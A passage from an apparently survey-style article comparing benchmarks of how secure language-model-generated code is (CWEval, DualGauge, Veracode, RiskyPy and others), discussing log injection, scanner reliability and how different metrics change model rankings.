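X-Request-Id: 42
Set-Cookie: session=abc
```

The visitor's browser stores the cookie. If the visitor then logs in under that session, the attacker, who knows the session's name, may be able to use the account. *SoK* (2026), a study of secure code generation, describes this mistake in a program from Safecoder, a method for training models to write secure code. The program checked the header's name and whether the value could be encoded as UTF-8, but it did not block the line break.

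Neither weakness is hard to fix. GitHub's *Log Injection*, a help page for CodeQL, recommends deleting line breaks from text before logging it. The header function needs one more check, for `\r` and `\n`. The models are therefore unlikely to be failing from a lack of skill.

Cannavale and colleagues attribute log injection flaws to habits in the training data and to prompts that give no hint of danger. This is plausible, since most published logging code probably does pass text through without cleaning it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that when models refined their own code, log injection was the weakness they introduced most often, apparently because they added log lines to make the program easier to read and maintain but did not clean the text that went into them.

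Habit can't be the whole explanation. Path traversal is also common in human code, and CWEval's prompts contain no warning about it either. Yet the GPT family's rate for it fell from 1.00 to zero in Cannavale and colleagues' chart (their text gives 0.18), and Claude's fell from 0.99 to 0.44. GPT-5.2 had started to work out the full path of a file before using it, while Llama 3.3 still unpacked archives to whatever path was specified in them. The closed models improved on file paths but not on line breaks, and nobody outside the companies knows why.

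CWEval tests both weaknesses in all five of its main languages, for a total of at least ten tasks. The two weaknesses probably account for nine or ten of the 12 tasks left in GPT-5.2's gap at *k* = 10. Llama 4 Scout would still have about 20 tasks in its gap from other weaknesses. A benchmark without line-break attacks might have shown almost no gap for GPT-5.2 after ten attempts, and one with more of them would have made the model look much worse.

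The practical harm from these failures is also debatable. Django and Node.js reject header values that contain line breaks, so the attack on the function above would fail in many applications. Log systems that store entries as JSON write a line break as visible characters. A programmer could reasonably argue that this protection belongs in the framework, not in every function. But Python's standard logging module doesn't provide it, and someone who asks a model for a logging function may not know that.

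The log results are some evidence against the concern that newer models may have trained on CWEval's published tasks and solutions. Cannavale and colleagues argue that such training would only strengthen their conclusion, because models that had seen the answers still wrote insecure code. That argument works for a model family that did not improve, but GPT's biggest gains came after the benchmark was public, so memorised solutions could explain them. However, a model that had memorised the benchmark should also have learned the secure way to log a message, and GPT-5.2 never used it.

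### DualGauge

The widest gap reported for this view comes from DualGauge, a benchmark developed at the University at Buffalo. In the master's project report *DUALGUAGE*, Pathak (2025) tested 21 models on 287 tasks. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort passed all the functional tests on 45.42% of the tasks, but passed all the functional and security tests on only 5.99%. No other model scored higher on the combined measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell from 39.15% to 2.85% when the security tests were included.

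A DualGauge task is a description in ordinary language, with no function signature, code to complete or list of libraries, so the same task can be used for Python, C++ and JavaScript. Each task has about six or seven functional tests and as many security tests. Three language models generated draft tests, and human experts corrected them, removed some and added others.

A language model working as an agent then gets each generated program to run. It installs missing packages and writes a script to feed in the inputs, but it isn't allowed to repair the program itself. DualGauge scores functional tests by comparing the output with the expected output, but it can't rely on this comparison for security tests. If a program receives the path of a forbidden file and returns nothing, it may have refused the path or may have opened the file and then failed to read it. DualGauge therefore records which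 lines of the program ran, and a language model reads this record and decides whether the program withstood the attack.

The research group's own paper has different numbers. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, since revised, use a larger set of 307 tasks and report each language separately. Pathak, who is also one of the paper's authors, gives a single figure per model. Both tested GPT-5 at medium effort with one program per task:

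| | Pathak | Patir and colleagues, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests passed | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Security tests passed | 48.7% | 72.7% |
| Tasks with all functional tests passed | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| Tasks with all tests passed | 6.0% | 14.8% |

In C++ and JavaScript, the last figure is about 8%. GPT-5 passed nearly the same share of functional tests in both versions, but its pass rate on security tests rose by 24 points. The tasks, tests and judging all changed between versions, and neither text separates their effects. Of the working programs, 87% failed on security in Pathak's version and 62% in the later one. The fall from 45% to 6% is therefore a poor figure to quote on its own, although even the later result is far worse than any GPT-5.2 result on CWEval.

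### Why DualGauge finds a wider gap than CWEval

The choice of models does not explain the difference. Patir and colleagues compared the share of working and secure programs for three models that had results on both benchmarks:

| Model | DualGauge | CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.4% |

The number of attempts explains a little of the difference from CWEval's results. When Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5 five attempts per task instead of one, its combined score across the three languages rose from 10.3% to 23.7%, which is still well below CWEval's figures.

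The number of security tests per task matters more. Both benchmarks have a task about loading YAML data. In CWEval, calling the library's safe loader is enough to pass the security tests. In DualGauge, the program must also reject a file name that leads outside the permitted folder and withstand a small file whose internal references expand to fill the memory. A program whose only protection is the safe loader could therefore pass in CWEval and fail in DualGauge.

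A program has to pass every test to count as secure, and small failure rates add up quickly. If it has a chance *q* of passing each of *m* tests, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all is

$$q^{m}$$

If a program has an independent 90% chance of passing each of six tests, it has a 53% chance of passing all of them. Real failures cluster in certain programs, so the drop is smaller than this calculation predicts, but it is still large. GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests in Python but passed the full set on only 34.5% of tasks. Requiring code to pass every test is reasonable for security, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

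Patir and colleagues also examined some of the failed programs by hand. In nine of ten failures to control input, the program contained a check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but the attack got past it. These models seem to detect a danger but guard against only part of it. Among the functional failures, fourteen of fifteen programs returned their results in the wrong form, for example wrapped in unrequested JSON. CWEval avoids most of these errors by supplying the function's first line.

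The judge is a more serious problem. Patir and colleagues checked it against human verdicts on 153 security tests, and it recognised 85.7% of the passes. The other 14.3% were secure results that it marked as failures. If such errors were independent, a program that withstood six attacks would get six correct verdicts only 40% of the time:

$$0.857^{6}\approx 0.40$$

The judge also passes some insecure programs, which has the opposite effect, but a single wrong failure is enough to disqualify a secure program. Patir and colleagues found that the judge's errors hardly affect the ranking of the models. They describe its strictness as conservative because it cannot make models look safer than they are. But strictness widens the measured gap between working and secure code, so it is not conservative for estimating the size of that gap.

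The judge's instructions add to this. According to the paper, a program passes if the attack fails for any reason. But under the prompt that Patir and colleagues published, the judge must fail a program that has no explicit protection, even if the attack does not succeed. CWEval would pass such a program.

Models do better on the two line-break weaknesses in DualGauge than in CWEval. DualGauge's ten main models passed an average of 45% to 49% of the log injection tests, depending on the language, and about 63% of the response splitting tests. These figures include programs that didn't work, some of which may never have written the log line. They still suggest that the near-total failure on CWEval is partly due to its particular tasks.

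Patir and colleagues conclude that secure code does not simply emerge from stronger coding ability. Their results for four sizes of Qwen 3 let one check this for a single family in Python:

| Parameters | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 18.3% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 14 billion | 27.4% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 32 billion | 31.1% | 8.3% | 27% |

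The gap between the first two columns widens from 8 points to 23, which is what Patir and colleagues mean by function gaining faster. But the last column, the share of working programs that were secure, also rises. The larger models wrote more working programs that could be attacked because they wrote more working programs overall. In Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, the secure share rose from 14% in the smallest model to 30% in the next, then fell to about 25% in the two largest. So security improved somewhat with size in Qwen 3 but stopped improving early in Gemma 3, and even the largest Qwen 3 model left nearly three-quarters of its working programs open to attack.

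## The view that newer models write safer code, closed and open alike

Func-sec@1 measures how often a model writes code that both works and is secure, which is mainly what a developer upgrading to a newer model wants to know. The third view is based on this measure, which can rise even when the gap stays the same. On CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that func-sec@1 rose between the first and last flagship models in all seven families they followed, five of them open-weight.

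### Seven families, three versions each

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three successive flagship models, released between February 2024 and July 2026, from each of seven families, plus the compact models that some of the makers offer. The 12 closed models came from Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT), and the 20 open-weight models came from five Chinese companies: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax. The researchers left out Claude and Llama, which Cannavale and colleagues had already covered. Each model generated 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

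A gap remained in every model family. Among the families' last flagships, it ranged at *k* = 1 from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table shows how much each family's gap has changed since its first version, in percentage points. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and "n.s." means the change is not statistically significant.

| Family | Middle version, *k* = 1 | Last version, *k* = 1 | Middle version, *k* = 50 | Last version, *k* = 50 |
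|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Google | −6.5 | −2.7 (n.s.) | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 (n.s.) | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | +1.0 (n.s.) | −5.6 | −0.2 (n.s.) | −8.5 |
| Qwen | +0.5 (n.s.) | −5.0 | +7.4 | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Z.ai | −1.4 (n.s.) | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | +0.5 (n.s.) | −3.7 | +3.6 | n.s. |

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that every family had narrowed its gap significantly by its last version for at least one of the two values of *k*. Testing two values gives each family two chances to reach significance. Halving the usual 5% threshold corrects for this, and all seven families still show significant narrowing. Under a much stricter correction for all 14 tests of the last versions, only OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax do, so the evidence is weaker for Google, Qwen and Moonshot.

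### Google's models got safer while their gap barely moved

Google's func@1 rose from 0.69 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together with the last gap and the change in the gap, this implies roughly the following results for 100 first answers:

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 31 | 6 |
| Working but insecure | 31 | 28 |
| Working and secure | 38 | 66 |
| Insecure share of working programs | 45% | 30% |

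Google's secure answers went up by 28, more than in any other family, while its gap narrowed by only three points. The gap measures insecure programs as a share of all answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produces many more working programs. If 45% of those had still been insecure, the gap would have grown to about 0.42. Google's code became much safer as measured by the conditional vulnerability rate.

The same arithmetic weakens a comparison made by Santos de Moura and colleagues. As evidence that closed models are not safer as a group, they note that Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 0.28 is close to the 0.296 that Cannavale and colleagues measured for Llama 4 Scout. But Scout wrote a working program for only about 89% of the tasks even with ten attempts, so its func@1 can't be higher than 0.89. At least 33% of its working programs were therefore insecure, and probably more.

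### OpenAI's improvement came in one step

OpenAI's models began with almost the same gap as Google's, about 0.30 for GPT-4o. The gap fell to about 0.10 with GPT-5, as func-sec@1 rose several times as much as func@1. Eleven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 0.13. The statistical tests compare each version only with the first, so this small increase may be chance, but there is no sign of further progress.

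Cannavale and colleagues found similar results for GPT models. At *k* = 1, the gap fell from 0.360 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.144 for GPT-5.2, which confirms that their 21.6-point improvement is for single attempts.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) also suggests that OpenAI's models stopped improving on security after GPT-5. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tests models on 80 short completion tasks with its own static scanner. GPT-5.5 led its summer 2026 ranking, passing 68% of tasks, but GPT-5 mini had led the year before with 72%. Veracode does not run functional tests, so neither figure measures how much of the code worked.

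Veracode uses its results to argue against the view that newer models write safer code. Across four rounds and more than 100 models, the average pass rate rose only from 55% in the first report to 56% in 2026. But the tasks cover only four weaknesses, in equal numbers. Over the whole series, models passed 87% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. A model that always handled the first two weaknesses correctly and never the last two would score 50%, and six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%. The benchmark can show little progress on weaknesses that models already handle well, and it does not test path traversal, where several model families improved. The flat average does show that models have not improved on some common weaknesses, as do the log injection results on CWEval.

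### Middle versions that lost security

Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all had a wider gap at their middle version for *k* = 50, though not for *k* = 1. The two can diverge because func-sec@50 is very sensitive to rare successes. Suppose that 2 of a model's 100 programs for some task work and are secure. The chance that 50 programs drawn from the 100 include at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{\binom{98}{50}}{\binom{100}{50}}=1-\frac{50\times 49}{100\times 99}\approx 0.75$$

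If the next version writes no secure program for this task, func-sec@1 for the task falls by only 0.02, while func-sec@50 falls by 0.75. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the middle versions lost the ability to solve some tasks securely. A developer who takes the first answer would hardly notice this loss. It matters more to someone who generates many programs and uses a security test to pick one, because none of the programs for those tasks would be safe.

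All three families recovered with their last version, so a comparison of only the first and last would have missed the loss.

### Whether closed models lead

All five open-weight families in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study improved, so Llama's stagnation in Cannavale and colleagues' study is not typical of open-weight models. The difference is small, though, since Llama's gap narrowed by 2 points and the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax narrowed by 4 to 6, about the size of change that Cannavale and colleagues had called practically marginal. But these four families made their gains in five to eleven months from first to last version, while OpenAI's versions spanned more than two years.

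Results on individual weaknesses mostly don't divide between closed and open models either. GPT-5.6 Sol eliminated cross-site scripting from its working programs, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax reduced it sharply. All of Qwen's working programs remained vulnerable to it, and Moonshot's results got worse. On path traversal, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro brought the vulnerability rate below one half. On XPath injection (CWE-643), where user input alters a query to an XML document, OpenAI's models solved the problem and the Moonshot and Z.ai flagships came close, but most of the working programs from DeepSeek and Google's flagship remained vulnerable.

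The exception is improper verification of a cryptographic signature (CWE-347), where all the closed families improved and no open-weight family made a comparable gain. The insecure programs check a token's signature with the right key but accept any signing algorithm from a family called HMAC, when they should insist on one. The choice of language matters even more here than the choice of model. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs had this weakness and 71% of the C programs, but only 4% of the Python programs. Python's library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so nearly every model writes something like this:

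```python
data = jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

In C, models often have to write the protection themselves, and 27 of the 32 models had their highest rate of insecure working programs in that language. C also improved least in the Google, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax families. In Go and Python, for example, a single call makes user text safe for a web page, and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never leaves those programs open to cross-site scripting. All its working C programs for the same weakness were insecure. A developer who writes C may therefore see much less improvement than the overall figures show, except with OpenAI's models, which improved most in C.

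#### Current scores on CWEval

Open-weight models may still trail closed ones despite similar progress. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested 13 recent models on CWEval. The closed models had a func-sec@1 of about 73% to 75%, and the leading open-weight models had 57% to 69%. This is the best evidence that closed models lead, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored 66% in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, which would fall within the open-weight range.

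Kadam also reports a correlation of 0.95 between security and coding ability. This supports the view that better models write safer code, but func-sec@1 would rise somewhat with coding ability even if working code became no safer, because more of the programs would work. This accounts for part of Gemini's rise from 38% to 66%, since it would have reached about 52% even with its old rate of insecure code.

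#### The licence comparison in A.S.E.

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark led by Tencent, tested 18 closed and eight open-weight models on filling in missing code in real web projects, and used static analysis to judge the security of the result. An open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, had the highest security score, 48.0 out of 100. The highest-scoring closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 46.7. The median score was 37.9 for the open-weight models and 30.3 for the closed ones.

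Lian and colleagues say only that the difference between the leading models is narrow, and the data can't support a stronger claim. An answer that could not be merged into the project also scored zero for security. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.4 because almost none of its code could be merged, so its score doesn't measure how safely it writes code. Several cheap closed models, such as o3-mini and Grok-3-mini, also lower the closed median. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a closed licence makes a model's code more secure.

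The A.S.E. results contain a counterexample to the claim that newer models are safer. Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and produced a slightly higher share of usable code (92.4% against 91.6%), but its security score was 12 points lower, at 34.8. Cannavale and colleagues found no such loss between the same two models on CWEval. A.S.E. covers only four weaknesses and checks code with static rules instead of attacks, and half of its tasks are in PHP, which CWEval does not include. An improvement on one benchmark can evidently disappear or reverse on another.

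#### Choosing the safer of two functions

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a different task: choosing between two versions of a real function, one from before a security flaw was fixed and one from after. The functions came from a public database of security flaws in software products. The standard prompt didn't mention security, and random guessing would score 0.5.

On 500 pairs in C and C++, scores ranged from 0.480 for Mistral Large to 0.878 for GLM-5, an open-weight model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.866, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.864 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 0.858. At this sample size, each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the top four models effectively tied. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.652, although the DeepSeek family improved the most of the open-weight families on CWEval. Scores vary far more among the open-weight models than between the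 open-weight and closed groups.

Damie and colleagues also report a steady rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.752) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.808) to Claude Opus 4.6 (0.864). Only the first increase is between an older and a newer model of the same class, because Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line.

They argue that a model unable to recognise the safer function is unlikely to write one. That seems right, but a model that can recognise the safer function will not necessarily write it. ChatGPT, for example, explained flaws in code it had just written. Recognising the safer function may also be easier than it looks. A fix often adds a visible check, such as making sure a pointer is not empty before copying from it, so a model could do well by preferring the version with more checks. The fixed versions are also the ones that remain in public code, so models have probably seen them more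 often.

### Flagship and compact models

Compact models cost less and run faster, and some open-weight ones fit on a developer's own hardware. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 compact models with the flagship of the same stage, each at two values of *k*. They found no significant difference in 13 of the 22 comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap.

Some models appear twice in that count. When each pair of models is counted once, the compact model was significantly worse in six, better in one, and not significantly different in four. The penalty also became less common over time. At *k* = 50, the first compact models from Google, OpenAI and Qwen all had wider gaps than their flagships, but among the last compact models from these developers, only OpenAI's did. At *k* = 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and DeepSeek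 V4 Flash's was 5.9 points wider than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A buyer could miss the DeepSeek difference more easily, because V4 Flash wrote working code nearly as often as V4 Pro and a functional test would not reveal the wider gap.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only compact model that beat its flagship, with a gap at *k* = 1 that was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It is also six months newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two models wrote working and secure code equally often. The Flash model's gap was narrower because about 5 in 100 of its answers were broken where the Pro model's worked but were insecure. Broken code is less dangerous because a programmer will notice it.

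GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as GLM 4.7 but wrote less working code, so its conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure, was higher. This contradicts the conclusion of Santos de Moura and colleagues that the model is weaker overall but not less secure in particular.

Other evidence on size is mixed. Lian and colleagues found that security scores in the Qwen3 Instruct series rose from 33.6 to 45.5 to 48.0 as the models got larger, but levelled off in the older Qwen2.5-Coder series. In Veracode's tests, models with more than 100 billion parameters passed 53% of the tasks, and smaller models passed 51%.

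### General-purpose and code-specialised models

The larger Qwen 3 Coder, the least secure of the three Qwen flagships, is the main evidence that specialising in code harms security. Its gap at *k* = 50 was 7.4 points wider than its predecessor's, the largest increase in any family. But the cause could be its lack of built-in reasoning rather than its specialisation in code.

Moonshot's models allow a better comparison, because all three reason before they answer and have about a trillion parameters. The gap at *k* = 1 was 3.7 points narrower for the latest, the specialist Kimi K2.7 Code, than for the general-purpose Kimi K2. Because K2.7 Code is also newer, specialisation may still have reduced its security, but by less than the other changes improved it.

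Both code-specialised models in TOSSS, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral's Codestral, finished among the bottom four. Codestral did worse when the prompt asked for the more secure version, falling from 0.680 to 0.608 in C and C++. Damie and colleagues suggest that the makers of such models focus on working, fluent code during training. However, Codestral scored 0.680 against 0.480 for Mistral Large, the same company's general-purpose model. Two specialised models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of specialising from the general quality of those companies' models.

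In Veracode's much larger collection, specialists and general-purpose models have nearly the same average pass rate, at 51% and 52% respectively. The evidence suggests that buying a specialist brings no extra security, since no specialist clearly outperforms the best general-purpose models in any of these comparisons. It does not show that specialisation makes code less secure.

### Other explanations for the improvement

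CWEval's tasks and secure solutions became public in January 2025. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, the first GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models came out before then. The later ones, and all the Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax models, came out afterwards. If training on the published tasks had helped, the first three families should have improved more than the other four, and they largely did. OpenAI and DeepSeek had the largest reductions in the gap at *k* = 1, and Google had the largest rise in func-sec@1. But these three families also had 16 to 26 months to improve, against 5 to 11 months for the others, so ordinary progress could also explain the pattern. The continued failures on log injection are evidence against memorisation, as they are in Cannavale and colleagues' results.

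Built-in reasoning is another possible explanation, because OpenAI's one large improvement came when it switched to reasoning models. But it can't explain the trend everywhere, since DeepSeek's models answered without reasoning at all three stages and their gap still narrowed by 9 points. The Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax models reasoned at all three stages and also improved.

The older closed models' scores also come from a slightly different version of CWEval. Santos de Moura and colleagues reused Peng and colleagues' results for the first GPT and Gemini models, but corrected three of the 119 tests for their own runs. They call the corrections minor, and three tests could not produce a change as large as OpenAI's, though they could matter more for Google's 2.7-point change.

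If compression made the open-weight models' code less secure, those models are closer to the closed ones in security than these results show. Compression is less likely to have caused the improvement within a family, since nearly all the open-weight models were compressed, including the first in each family.

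## How the choice of measure and set-up changes the ranking

The three views rest partly on different measures: scans of every answer, the functionality-security gap and func-sec@1. The top-ranked model can change with the measure, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

### Two models and four measures

Suppose models A and B each write one program for each of the same 100 tasks, and a scanner flags every insecure working program but no broken ones.

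| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 63 | 32 |
| Working but insecure | 27 | 8 |
| Broken | 10 | 60 |

Model B wins on the first three measures below, and model A wins on the last:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without a warning | 73% | 92% | How many files pass a scan? |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 30% | 20% | How likely is a working program to be insecure? |
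| Functionality-security gap | 27 points | 8 points | How many requests in 100 produce a program that works but can be attacked? |
| func-sec@1 | 63% | 32% | How many requests in 100 produce a program that works and is secure? |

The scan result is of little use for choosing a model, because 60 of B's 92 clean programs don't work. Each of the other three figures is useful to someone. A developer who repeats every request until the program works, and checks nothing else, is safer with B, though B is slower. If every request had the average chance of success, getting 100 working programs would take about 111 requests to A, with 30 of the programs insecure, or 250 requests to B, with 20 insecure. A developer who also runs security tests is better off with A, because getting 100 secure programs would take about 159 requests to A and 313 to B. The gap measures insecure programs per request, but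 it doesn't include the 60 programs that B failed to deliver and that someone still has to write.

The conditional rate can also mislead because it is calculated on different tasks for each model. Suppose B's 40 working programs solve the 40 easiest tasks, and A also solved those tasks, 6 of them insecurely. A's rate on them is 15%, lower than B's 20%. A's overall rate is higher than B's only because A also solved 50 harder tasks, 21 of them insecurely. Comparing the rates only on tasks that both models solved would remove this effect.

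*SoK*, a systematisation of research on secure code generation by the Buffalo group behind DualGauge, contains a real case much like this one. The group tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval's 119 tasks in several set-ups, with one program per task. In one set-up, the model reviewed its own code for security problems and then rewrote it, a method called recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). In another, it worked as an agent with access to files and a command line.

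| | RCI | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 71 | 115 |
| Working and secure programs | 68 | 109 |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Functionality-security gap | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |

RCI wins narrowly on the last two measures, yet the agent wrote 41 more secure programs.

Scanning code for vulnerabilities without testing whether it works can mislead far more. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that CodeQL rated 64.8% of SafeCoder's programs as secure, but only 3.0% were both secure and functional. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a method meant to improve security produced a function that does nothing.

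### What scanners miss

Real scanners are much less reliable than the one in the example. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite results for the code Copilot wrote for the 130 samples in Siddiq and Santos's *SecurityEval Dataset*. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 cases (18.46%), while human readers found it in 96 (73.84%).

If a scanner missed the same share of every model's flaws, all the scores would be too good but the ranking would survive. The ranking changes when a scanner catches one model's mistakes more often than another's, and that can depend on coding style. Peng and colleagues examined a CodeQL rule for programs that check web addresses carelessly. The rule looks for the Python operations `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. The two functions below, written for illustration, should accept only hosts that belong to example.com:

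```python
def is_ours_v1(host):
    return host.endswith("example.com")

def is_ours_v2(host):
    return host[-11:] == "example.com"
```

Both accept `evil-example.com`, which anyone could register. The second contains none of the three operations, so the rule doesn't flag it. A model that more often writes code in the second style would get a better security score for the same mistake. Peng and colleagues also found a secure program that the rule flagged.

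Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, provide evidence that this affects real comparisons. They ran two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on Python programs for three benchmarks and compared the warnings with a separate security check. SecEvalPlus has security tests, and BaxBench attacks running web applications. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, built the third set of tasks, for which a language model judged security. The table gives shares of working programs:

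| Benchmark | Model | Flagged by a scanner | Insecure by the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.5% | 62.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5 72B | 5.4% | 81.1% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.3% | 41.0% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5 72B | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.6% | 45.5% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5 72B | 76.8% | 58.0% |

On BaxBench, the two models were 3 points apart when measured by scanners and 20 points apart when measured by attacks. On RiskyPy, the order reverses. Warnings were also a poor guide to whether an individual program could be attacked. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 39% of DeepSeek's flagged applications and 41% of all its working ones. The most common warning there was about servers that accept connections from any address, which the tasks explicitly require.

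The reversal on RiskyPy is less certain than the difference on BaxBench, because it depends on the language model's judgement. When two experts labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs by whether they contained any exploitable weakness, they agreed with each other on only 33, and the language-model judge agreed with each of them on 36 or 37. Reviewers who look for one named weakness agree much more often, as they did in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026).

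Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labelled 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o and found the targeted weakness in 39%. Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. Its recall and precision imply that it missed about 195 of the 421 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 others. CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs and found only a third of the vulnerable ones.

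Two scanners can also disagree about whether a change helped. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code from ordinary prompts with code from prompts that asked for security. CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the code from the security prompts (29, compared with 37), while Snyk Code found more (12, compared with 10). These figures don't count how often each type occurred, so neither result establishes whether the security prompts made the code safer.

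Scanners remain useful because they are inexpensive to run and give the same result every time. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) defends CodeQL as a proxy for security when its rules suit the tasks. Twelve of the study's 41 rules were specific to its scenarios, and a second benchmark added another scanner as a check. This defence is weakest when a scanner also helped to write the code. Lunghi and colleagues tested methods that feed a scanner's warnings back to the model. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the separate judge confirmed a significant gain in working and secure code in only two.

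### How RiskyPy chose its tasks

A task that no model can solve reveals nothing about security, and neither does one that every model solves safely. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues built RiskyPy to avoid both. They listed 12 areas of programming where mistakes are dangerous, such as database queries and reading files, and combined them in ones, twos and threes:

$$\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{3}=298$$

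A DeepSeek model wrote a Python task that didn't mention security for each combination. A task passed if Ministral 3B, a small model, produced a working program for it and GPT-4o mini's code triggered a warning from Bandit or Semgrep. DeepSeek could rewrite a task that failed either check, up to three times in a row. Removing near-duplicates left 101 tasks.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues then tested two models that had played no part in the selection. They used the 101 tasks they had kept and 176 they had dropped for being too hard:

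| Model | Tasks | Working programs | Working programs with no Bandit warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Kept | 58 of 101 | 3 (5%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Dropped | 36 of 176 | 7 (19%) |
| Seed-Coder 8B | Kept | 73 of 101 | 2 (3%) |
| Seed-Coder 8B | Dropped | 72 of 176 | 22 (31%) |

The choice of tasks made a tenfold difference to the share of Seed-Coder's working programs that were clean. It also reversed the ranking of the two models, but Qwen's lead on the kept tasks is only three programs to two and could easily be chance. The low scores on the kept tasks, like Pearce and colleagues' 40% for Copilot, are weak evidence about everyday use.

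Selecting tasks by scanner excludes weaknesses that scanners can't recognise. RiskyPy's findings include no cases of missing authorisation (CWE-862), although its makers set out to cover it. The method would also put GPT-4o mini at a disadvantage in any ranking on these tasks, because every task was selected after that model wrote code that a scanner flagged. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge the scanner bias and plan to add independent checks.

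### Hints in the prompt

Peng and colleagues kept words such as "safe" and "unsafe" out of CWEval's standard prompts, because such words had sometimes given the danger away in earlier benchmarks. The version that does ask for secure code adds a single sentence, which changed the order of two models on func-sec@10:

| Model | Standard prompt | With the security sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 64.1% |
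| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56.5% | 66.3% |

Claude gained more from the added security reminder, so a study that used it would rank Claude first, though at *k* = 1 GPT-4o mini stayed ahead with either prompt. The reminder tests whether a model can act on a request for security, which is a different ability.

Prompts can also suggest insecure code, as CWEval's does when it imports the unsafe YAML loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues found another example in the tasks on unpacking archives. The C and C++ prompts include a sample extraction routine that doesn't check file paths, and the models copied it. The Go prompt has no such sample, and in most Go programs the models wrote their own check. Part of the difference between languages in these tasks therefore comes from the prompts.

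### Output limits and temperature

Santos de Moura and colleagues raised CWEval's output limit from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 for most models. A program cut off by the limit usually doesn't work, so under the old limit, the scores of models that reason before answering would have depended as much on the limit as on the models themselves.

A short token limit can make a model look safer, because the gap narrows when more programs break. If the limit cut off a third of model A's working programs, secure and insecure alike, the gap would fall from 27 points to 18. The limit may also cut off secure programs more often, because their extra checks use more tokens.

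Temperature changes how often a model departs from its favourite solution. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and its probability at temperature *T* is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

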